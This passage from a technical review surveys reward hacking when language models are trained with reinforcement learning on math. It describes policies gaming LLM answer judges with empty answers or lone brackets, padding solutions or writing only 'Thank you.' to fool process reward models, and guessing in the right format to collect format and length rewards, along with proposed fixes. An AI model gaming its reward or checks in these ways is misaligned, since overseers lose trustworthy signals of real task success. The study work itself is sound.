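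This run used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, so the failure does not depend on GRPO's way of computing advantages. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated their training run with ten random seeds, so their results are less likely to be bad luck than those of a single run. They used GRPO to train a very small policy (0.5 billion parameters) on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, again giving a one-word verdict. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Across both datasets, 88% of the outputs that the judge wrongly accepted were empty. Gupta and Joshi add that collapsing policies mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 of the 500 training steps.

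Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepts at least 200 (2.5%) of the 8,000 outputs the policy writes during training. This is a fairly low threshold, and many runs were far worse. The average on MATH was 655 false positives per run, and in five of the ten runs the policy's outputs had shrunk to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end.

The ten runs used the same policy, judge and problems but different seeds, and half of them stayed below the threshold. So when a single run in another experiment shows no reward hacking, the judge may be robust, or the policy may not have found the exploit yet.

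A stronger policy seems to help somewhat. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the same judge, Li and colleagues counted 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below their threshold. This policy can solve more of the problems, so it has more correct solutions to learn from. However, there were only three runs, and the highest count was close to the threshold.

### Why did accuracy on fixed data not predict this?

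The labelled data in *From Accuracy to Robustness* consisted of solutions by competent models that were trying to solve the problem. Such models almost never answer with a lone bracket, so a judge could accept every lone bracket as correct and still get a perfect score on this data.

Training also produces far more outputs than any such test contains. The labelled dataset has 8,000 examples, while the policy had written about 3.7 million solutions by iteration 450, and the outputs that the judge wrongly accepted had become increasingly common. Accuracy on fixed data measures how often the judge is right on typical outputs, but training favours the outputs that score best, however unusual.

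The fine-tuning had little room to improve the results. On the labelled solutions to DeepScaleR problems, the rule checker and the untrained judge together already recognised 96.8% of correct answers, and fine-tuning the judge raised this to 97.3%. The large improvement from 0.49 to 0.62 applies only to the few answers that the rule checker had rejected.

An obvious remedy is to test judges on meaningless answers too. The researchers did this after the training runs, using 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of them on average and the untrained judge 12.3%, which fits the training results. The results for random characters fit less well, because the untrained judge accepted them more often than the fine-tuned one (20.8% against 10.6%), even though they were one of the two exploits against the fine-tuned judge.

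The researchers suspect that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the untrained judge. This is not very convincing, because the same policy wrote brackets for the fine-tuned judge, and the untrained judge accepted such symbols almost as often (23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5%). It seems more likely that these averages hide the cases in which a policy gains from fooling the judge. A policy that solves about half its training problems gains nothing on average from an answer that the judge accepts a quarter of the time. It can gain from particular strings that the judge accepts much more often, or by using such answers on problems it cannot solve. Whether a policy finds such a string early enough may be partly luck, as the results from Li and colleagues' ten seeds suggest.

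Li and colleagues also tested judges on fixed sets of misleading strings, which replaced the whole solution. Comparing the results on MATH with what happened in training shows how badly such a test can mislead:

| Judge | Problems on which at least one test string fooled the judge | Training against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
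| general-verifier | 0.0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

Omni-Judge, a model built for grading mathematics, was vulnerable to strings that the small policy never produced. General-verifier had a weakness that the test strings did not cover. When the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-verifier generated the missing answer itself and then accepted it.

Testing general-verifier on blank answers would have shown beforehand that it could be gamed. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems.

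General-verifier did well in *From Accuracy to Robustness* but failed in every run here, so whether a judge can be gamed also depends on the setup. In the successful runs, it was used after a rule checker and saw only the final answer extracted from the solution, so an unfinished solution gave it little to judge. The policy was also 14 times larger and had less to gain from an exploit. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

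A judge's accuracy still matters, although high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy on fixed data made a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

### The judge that held up

One model-based judge, xVerify-3B, passed both kinds of test in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. It is a *discriminative* judge, meaning that it gives a verdict without first writing any reasoning. It accepted only 0.4% of the meaningless and manipulative answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, using the same rule checker followed by xVerify-3B instead of the earlier judges. At every checkpoint they report, up to iteration 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose to 21.7%,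 compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint with the untrained judge.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, a judge that writes out its reasoning is easier to mislead, because the input can steer the reasoning, which then determines the verdict. Second, training a model only to separate correct from incorrect answers teaches it to ignore superficial features of the text, whereas a model that learns to write whole judgements may pick up on them.

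The misreading of a bracket as "a set containing 0.3" supports the first explanation, since it happened in the written reasoning. General-verifier's tendency to make up missing answers also supports it. But the judges in both collapse studies answered in one word, so they should have been safe if written reasoning were the main problem.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation, because they ran the same models with and without written reasoning. Each judge saw ten responses with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution". The table shows how often the judges accepted them, averaged over the ten responses:

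| Judge | GSM8K, one-word verdict | GSM8K, with reasoning | MATH, one-word verdict | MATH, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 82.8% |

Reasoning made the smallest Qwen judge much worse but halved the error rate of the small LLaMA judge on MATH. The version with reasoning also took a majority vote over five attempts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. So written reasoning can be a weakness, but removing it doesn't make a judge robust.

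The second explanation has better support. Zhao and colleagues also tested another group's judge, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 examples with yes-or-no labels. Across five datasets, it accepted the empty responses 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the original model, even though nobody had deliberately added such responses to its training data. Model size can't explain xVerify's result either, because the version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted even fewer of the meaningless answers than the one with 3 billion.

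Still, nobody has isolated the effect of the training objective, because xVerify and the fine-tuned judge also differ in training data and starting model. Isolating it would require training the same model on the same examples twice, once to give only verdicts and once to write reasoning first, and then training policies against both versions.

The fine-tuned judge's prompt may also have contributed to the collapse in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The untrained judge saw only the two answers and was told to reject nonsense such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge also saw the question and had no such instruction. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the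 reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. But including the question can't fully explain the collapse, because *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports including it for all the fine-tuned judges, and xVerify was not hacked.

xVerify's result in training is encouraging but rests on little evidence. The researchers report accuracy for this run on only one benchmark, and the seed-to-seed variation in other experiments makes it hard to know how much to read into a run without hacking. A robust judge also doesn't guarantee a large benefit. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, replacing a rule checker with xVerify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

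### Retraining the judge

If a judge accepts meaningless outputs, developers can collect such outputs, label them as wrong and train the judge on them. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B, using 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included both realistic wrong answers and strings known to fool judges. They then repeated the training runs with ten new policies per dataset:

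| Result on MATH | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy of the policy's outputs | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs that ended in very short outputs | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

None of the ten GSM8K runs collapsed either. Over both datasets, the number of empty outputs that the judge accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. Li and colleagues report that the retraining had this effect even though it targeted other kinds of string, so the judge seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers. The accuracy figures are only a rough guide, because an output counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or a matching number.

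Two runs still ended in very short outputs, so having few false positives does not guarantee that a policy is still writing proper solutions.

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method. They kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with human graders on ordinary solutions barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone cut the rate from the original model's 12.6% to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the new judge, so its robustness in training is unknown.

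It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. Gupta and Joshi report that newly found strings still fooled retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. They also note that retraining has been tested inside reinforcement learning with only one pair of policy and judge. That policy had 0.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might find exploits that the smaller one did not.

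## How are models that score each reasoning step gamed?

Policies have raised their scores from process reward models (PRMs) by padding solutions with harmless steps, planning without solving the problem, and replying with only "Thank you." Which of these a policy learns depends heavily on how training combines the step scores into a reward.

### What a step score means

The meaning of a step score depends on the PRM's training labels. A PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, estimates the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer, while one trained on human judgements, as in the PRM800K dataset, estimates whether the solution is free of errors so far.

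The correct score for a step depends on whether the PRM is meant to detect errors or to estimate the chance of success. Suppose a weak policy starts a very hard competition problem by writing that it will work step by step. A PRM that detects errors should score this line near 1 because it contains no error, while a PRM that estimates the chance of success should score it near 0 because the policy will almost certainly fail.

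The meaning of the scores also affects how to combine them into one score for the whole solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that taking the product or the minimum is reasonable if each score is the probability that a step is correct. If each score is instead a forecast of success, it argues that the last one already covers the whole solution, and that the forecasts shouldn't be multiplied because they depend on each other. When the task was to pick the best of several solutions, the last score worked better for PRMs trained on automatic continuations, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements by humans or language models. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found a similar split between PRMs trained on PRM800K and on *Math-Shepherd* labels. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) points out that even with a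 single PRM, different rules can rank the same solutions differently.

### Why a sum rewards padding

These comparisons are about choosing among finished solutions. Reinforcement learning, including GRPO with step scores, traditionally sums the rewards instead, crediting each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps.

Suppose an error-detecting PRM scores three solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies. Solution A is correct and has three steps. Solution B adds three lines to the start of Solution A that copy facts from the question. Solution C starts with the same three lines, but then mistakes the 8 dozen cookies for 8 and concludes that each person gets half a cookie.

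| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B: correct, padded | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 5.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| C: wrong, padded | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Summing the step scores gives the copied facts more reward than the mathematics, and the wrong solution C scores higher than the correct solution A. Subtracting the group's average doesn't fix this, because the average of all 14 step scores is 0.81, and each copied fact still scores above it and adds to the total.

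A and B have the same minimum. If the other scores don't change, an extra step can't raise the minimum, and it lowers the product unless it scores 1. Leaving out a step can't lower the minimum, so the easiest way to get a high minimum may be to write a single line that can't be wrong.

### Steps that are correct but useless

The clearest example of padding comes from an early study that used PPO rather than a group-based method. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the PRM's score for every step. Six steps scoring 0.9 each therefore added 5.4 to the reward, more than a correct final answer did.

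The training data for the process reward model (PRM) was labelled in the manner of *Math-Shepherd*, with a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer. A step that contributes nothing will often pass this test, because the model can still solve the problem afterwards.

During training, the policy wrote longer solutions with more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." (score 0.98) and "Solve." (0.93), followed by steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The PRM correctly scored much of this nonsense as poor, giving some of the later steps only 0.1 to 0.2. But the reward was the sum of the step scores, and none were negative, so even low-scoring steps added to the total, which reached 146.42.

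Gao and colleagues compared several rewards by the accuracy of the trained policy on MATH:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Correct answer + normalised step scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Correct answer + step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
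| Correct answer + step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The normalised scores follow DeepSeekMath, where step scores improved accuracy. Here they looked harmless at first but later ruined the policy. DeepSeekMath's run may have ended too early for this to happen, although the two setups differ in many other ways.

*Clip* and *Delta* are the two repairs that Gao and colleagues propose. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

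$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, solutions A and B in the cookie example both total −0.1, and solution C totals −1.4. Padding now earns nothing. But because steps can only lower the total, a solution with no steps would get the highest possible total. Clip therefore needs the reward for correct answers to make solving the problem score higher than writing no steps.

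Delta rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the correct-answer reward already covers it. For a solution with $K$ steps:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_k & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

These rewards sum to $r_k$ from step $k$ onwards, because all the later scores cancel. Solution A gets 0.1, 0.8 and 0, for a total of 0.9. Solution B gets 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, for a total of 0.95, so the three copied facts now add 0.05 instead of 2.85.

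Delta removes the incentive to write many steps, but it still leaves an incentive to write safe ones, because a copied fact scores higher than a risky calculation in the same place. Again, the reward for correct answers has to counteract this incentive.

The more common remedies, dividing the reward by the number of steps or penalising each step, did worse. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by hand and found that the padded version could still score higher under either remedy.

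Clip and Delta stopped the PRM from doing harm, but the PRM then added little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The gains were larger, 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most probable token.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

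Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute most reward hacking with PRMs to summing the step rewards. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They sampled eight solutions per problem and trained with RLOO, a group-based method that compares each solution with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

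One of their training examples shows that summing step scores can reward the wrong behaviour even without padding. The policy spent three steps planning and six on a solution that contained errors. This PRM can give negative scores, and it gave them to the incorrect steps. Before a baseline was subtracted, each step's score plus all later scores came to +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the three planning steps, and between −0.17 and −1.24 for the six solution steps. An update based on these sums makes planning more likely and solving less likely.

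The policy ended up only planning. When asked to add three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven titled steps about which identities might help but never calculated anything. Similar reward hacking occurs outside mathematics. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent trained with GRPO and a process reward kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the process reward early in training reduced the problem.

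PURE's *min-form credit assignment* finds the worst step, $w$, and gives every step up to and including it the same return:

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it. Later steps get nothing because they can't change the minimum. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight, with much larger weights for low scores:

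$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

The method then adds up these adjusted scores as usual. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the total follows the minimum. At the paper's setting of 0.1, solution A in the cookie example gets 0.84 and the padded solution B gets 0.87, so padding still raises the total slightly, but the total cannot exceed the highest step score. In the planning example, the approximation made the return negative for all nine steps and lowest at the first wrong step.

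Using the minimum made training much more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy, training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum, the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct answers. The policies trained with the PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps as those rewarded only for correct answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems.

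### "Thank you."

The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that used only the PRM. The policies ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing.

Their explanation is that the PRM scores each step using only the question and the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a full solution might still come after it.

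That explains the high score, and using the minimum step score as the reward encourages the behaviour. A policy that attempts a hard problem risks a low score on at least one step, and it can avoid that risk by writing one harmless line instead. If the step scores were summed, that line would at least earn less than a long series of good steps.

Cheng and colleagues also describe a hack that came from their choice of baseline. They initially subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions in the group from each step's reward. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8. After the subtraction, a solution with ten steps totals −0.2, while one with a single step totals +0.7. Their code started a new step at every blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines, which made the whole solution one step. The PRM could then give only one score for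 the entire solution. They avoided this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum output length rather than the actual length.

For the empty replies, their repair was to reward correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems, and to rely on the PRM alone for the rest. This kept training stable and gave the best average accuracy, 53.3%. However, most of the improvement comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the combination scored 46.0%, the PRM alone 45.4% and correct answers alone 45.3%. These are also the best checkpoints, so the figure for the PRM alone leaves out what happened after the policy began hacking. (*VeriGate* (2026) gives the PRM an even smaller role and uses its scores only when the rule checker rejects every output in a group.)

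Rewarding correct final answers alongside the PRM's scores doesn't always keep training stable either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a run that combined the two rewards, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and within five updates its accuracy had fallen sharply. Treating highly repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words that the repetition measure missed.

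### Two PRMs that failed in different ways

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 competition problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success, so the reward was the last step's score. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which detects errors, so the reward was the lowest step score.

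They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The two runs differed, though:

| | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | From about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Up to 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | At most 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| Typical output | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

The Qwen PRM's failure closely resembles the "Thank you." case, even though a different team trained the PRM. The sentence contains no error, so its score of 1.0 isn't strictly a mistake. The problem is using the absence of errors as a reward for solving problems. The Skywork PRM's error was more basic, because it predicted a high chance of success for solutions that were nearly all wrong.

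Tiwari and colleagues tested the policy on AIME 2025, which they had not used for training, to find out what it had learned from the Skywork PRM. They had the policy's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, then scored both versions. If the policy had learned better reasoning, the two scores should be roughly the same.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
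| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style.

The other 57% may not come from better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy may also have learned to choose content that the PRM overrates, such as needlessly sophisticated methods. Rephrasing would not remove that content. The 43% could also be too high if rephrasing lowers scores in general. Tiwari and colleagues could have checked this directly by rephrasing the solutions from before training, but they did not. When they rephrased ordinary solutions in a separate test, scores fell by only 0.02 on average, but that test used a larger version of the Skywork PRM.

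The Qwen PRM had looked more robust in other tests. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.45 for the larger Skywork PRM. When they inserted an unjustified assumption into a solution, the score fell by 0.78, compared with 0.15. They also searched for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and the search worked very well against the small Skywork PRM but not against the Qwen PRM.

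In training, however, the policy reached a perfect score from the Qwen PRM within 100 steps. The direct attack added text to a solution that already contained a mistake. When a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, extra text helps only if it changes how the PRM scores the mistake. A policy can more easily raise its score by leaving out the mistake along with the rest of the solution. As with answer judges, a test on fixed solutions did not reveal how the policy would behave in training.

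Tiwari and colleagues recommend training PRMs on altered solutions like those in their tests, testing them in actual reinforcement learning before use, and combining them with checks of the final answer. They also suggest combining PRMs that have different weaknesses. This might work because a PRM that estimates success ought to give a bare opening sentence a low score on such hard problems. They did not test any of these fixes in training.

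### Did the policy have anything better to learn?

A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost no AIME problems, so there is hardly any correct reasoning to reinforce, and the policy can raise its reward only by exploiting the PRM's errors. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, and accuracy in such a run might also have stayed near zero. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the PRM prevented the policy from learning mathematics.

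It does show that the PRMs were bad at scoring this policy's outputs. A reliable estimate of the chance of success would have stayed low throughout training, and a useful reward would not have given a perfect score to an opening sentence alone. But testing whether reward hacking also displaces real learning requires a policy that can already solve a fair share of its training problems.

In PURE, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved 71.8% of MATH-500 before training and 81.8% at its best checkpoint when trained with only a process reward model (PRM), but it still ended up hacking the reward.

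Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) repeated PURE's setup in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* with their own PRM, also trained on PRM800K. Their smallest policy had 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the one trained on AIME, but it specialised in mathematics and its training problems were easier. It reached 74.7% on MATH-500, compared with 70.0% when they rewarded only correct answers, and began hacking after several hundred steps. The 7-billion-parameter version, which had started stronger in PURE's tests, collapsed in fewer than 50 steps.

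The objection is right about what the AIME experiment can show, but it doesn't explain reward hacking with PRMs in general. Reward hacking also occurred when the policy had real progress to make, and the comparison between the two Qwen2.5-Math policies suggests that having room to improve doesn't reliably delay it either. However, training on process reward doesn't always fail. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, where the small policy could already solve a third of GSM8K, process reward alone worked best, and mixed rewards did better the more process reward they contained, reaching 61.1% when it made up 90% of the mix.

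### Is it inevitable?

Cheng and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable when a PRM of the current design is the only reward, but Gadetsky and colleagues found an exception. They trained another PRM on the same solutions from PRM800K and replaced the human labels with a language model's probabilities that each step was correct or incorrect, which it gave while judging several solutions together. They trained the PRM to find the most plausible position of the first error.

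With this unsupervised PRM as the only reward, both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training without signs of hacking. The larger one reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when trained with rewards only for correct answers. The supervised PRM used the same model and the same solutions but was much easier to exploit. Rewarding correct answers on 10% of the problems did not prevent the exploitation.

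Both PRMs score each step without access to later steps, so this limitation alone can't explain why policies end up writing "Thank you." A general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B policy eventually hacked the unsupervised PRM too. Gadetsky and colleagues don't know exactly why the unsupervised PRM held up better than the supervised one. When they used the PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, the two performed almost equally, averaging 60.1% for the unsupervised PRM and 60.0% for the supervised one.

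Cheng and colleagues suggested that a *generative* PRM, which writes out its assessment, might do better. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained one that reads the finished solution, explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole. They used it in GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and again the habits that the policy learned depended on how they combined the scores:

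- When 40% of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with one wrong step out of three gets two thirds of this part of the reward, but if the policy splits the two correct steps into eight, it gets eight ninths.
- When they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put everything in a single step. A correct step was then worth 1, compared with 0.2 in a solution with five steps.
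- When they didn't restrict the format, the policy added an unrelated, already solved problem after its solution. The PRM judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The last hack works only because the PRM reads the whole output, so switching to a generative PRM created a new weakness. Rahman and colleagues stopped the hack by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it. This rule also excludes replies such as "Thank you.", so we can't tell from the experiment whether the PRM would have rejected them itself.

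With that rule in place, using only the PRM's final verdict as the reward gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewarding correct answers. The PRM's judgements of individual steps helped most as a filter. The final verdict still set the advantage, but a step received it only if the PRM's judgement of that step agreed. This avoided punishing correct steps in failed solutions or rewarding wrong steps in successful ones. With the filter, average accuracy on three of the benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 44.0%. The filter still needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the policy wrote solutions so long that the PRM missed most of the mistakes.

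## How are rewards for format gamed?

Developers often add a reward for following a required format to the reward for a correct answer. Policies have gamed this combination by writing short wrong answers with the correct tags. The format score is still accurate, because these answers do follow the required format.

### Why reward format at all?

A rule checker has to find the final answer before comparing it with the reference. If a solution to the cookie problem ends with "so everyone gets half a dozen", a program that looks for a number in a box finds nothing and gives the solution a zero. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. In one audit they review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation.

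A fixed layout avoids many of these errors. The prompt might ask the policy to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, which also lets the developer pass only the answer to a judge. The format reward is then typically 1 if the output follows the layout and 0 otherwise, and training maximises a weighted sum:

$$R=r_{\text{correct}}+w\,r_{\text{format}}$$

A format reward and a reward model's preference for tidy, confident or long solutions can both produce neat wrong answers, but they are different problems. The reward model's preference is mixed into a single score, so researchers have to infer it, as Tiwari and colleagues did by rephrasing solutions. A format reward is a separate number that a developer can plot, reweight or remove. It also stops mattering once every output in a group has the tags, whereas a reward model that favours length can keep scoring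 longer solutions higher.

### When a weight of 0.2 counts as much as correctness

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns 0.2. The small weight looks like a guarantee that format stays a minor concern, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove it:

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four wrong answers, two of them well formatted | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
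| Two right and two wrong answers, no format reward | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Right with format, right without, wrong with, wrong without | 1.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0 | +1.18, +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 |

In the mixed group at the bottom, the weight works as intended: a correct answer raises the advantage by 1.96, and good formatting raises it by 0.39. In the group of four wrong answers, good formatting raises the advantage by 2, and would do so even with a weight of 0.02.

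Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derived the general formula while studying rewards for short outputs. For a main reward $R$ and a second reward $S$ with weight $\lambda$, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{d_R+\lambda\,d_S}{\mathrm{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

where $d_R$ and $d_S$ are the differences between the output's two rewards and the group's averages for them. If every answer is wrong, $R$ doesn't vary, and the formula reduces to $d_S/\mathrm{std}(S)$. The weight $\lambda$ has cancelled.

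The influence of a format reward therefore depends on how often the policy fails completely, and lowering the weight doesn't help on those problems. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with a deliberately silly second reward for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems had negative answers, and the second reward made up between 10% and 50% of the total weight. Smaller weights delayed the effect, but at every weight the policy ended up giving negative answers almost all the time, and its accuracy fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% when only correct answers were rewarded.

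The larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse under the same reward at a weight of 10%, which makes sense if it had fewer groups without a correct answer. But it did collapse at that weight when the second reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens, and its average output shrank to nine tokens. Neither reward was for format, but a typical collapsed output was a bare guess in a box, which is correctly formatted.

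Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so format's advantages would stay at ±0.1 in the group of four wrong answers, compared with ±0.5 in the group of two right and two wrong. *Multi-Reward Hacking* tried Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, and the policies collapsed in that case too.

### Three reasonable rewards, one bad policy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more realistic combination. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 competition-style problems, with eight outputs per problem and a limit of 3,000 tokens. Each output could earn up to 1 from each of three rewards with equal weight:

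- *Accuracy* was 1 if the extracted answer matched the reference.
- *Format* was 1 if the whole output consisted of a tagged reasoning block followed by a tagged answer block.
- *Length* was 1 for up to 2,800 tokens, then fell in a straight line to 0 at 3,000.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Most outputs were soon wrong but well formatted and within the length limit, so they scored 2 out of 3. The outputs also became much shorter, although the length reward did not increase below 2,800 tokens.

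The policy probably makes short guesses on hard problems because they always fit within the token limit. Yuan and colleagues note that on such problems the policy often hits the limit before it closes the tags, so it loses both the format and the length reward.

They call the failure *aggregation-induced reward hacking* because each reward is sensible by itself and the harm comes from adding them up. A correct answer without tags can get the same total as a wrong answer with tags. In their account, the policy learns the easy rewards first and then produces too few correct outputs to keep improving.

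The final results suggest that the sum was also the wrong target. The table shows averages over MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME. Its last column adds up the three scores, as the training reward did.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 1.38 |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 2.26 |
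| Adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 2.00 |

The policy trained with equal weights has the lowest accuracy and the highest summed reward. On AIME, its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8% while its summed reward rose from 0.61 to 1.94. A policy that solved every problem within 2,800 tokens would score 3, but one that can't do that maximises its reward by guessing in the right format.

The damage depended on the starting model. Training with equal weights raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from only 8.5% to 15.9%. That model had much more to gain from reinforcement learning, even with a flawed reward.

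### Changing the weights during training

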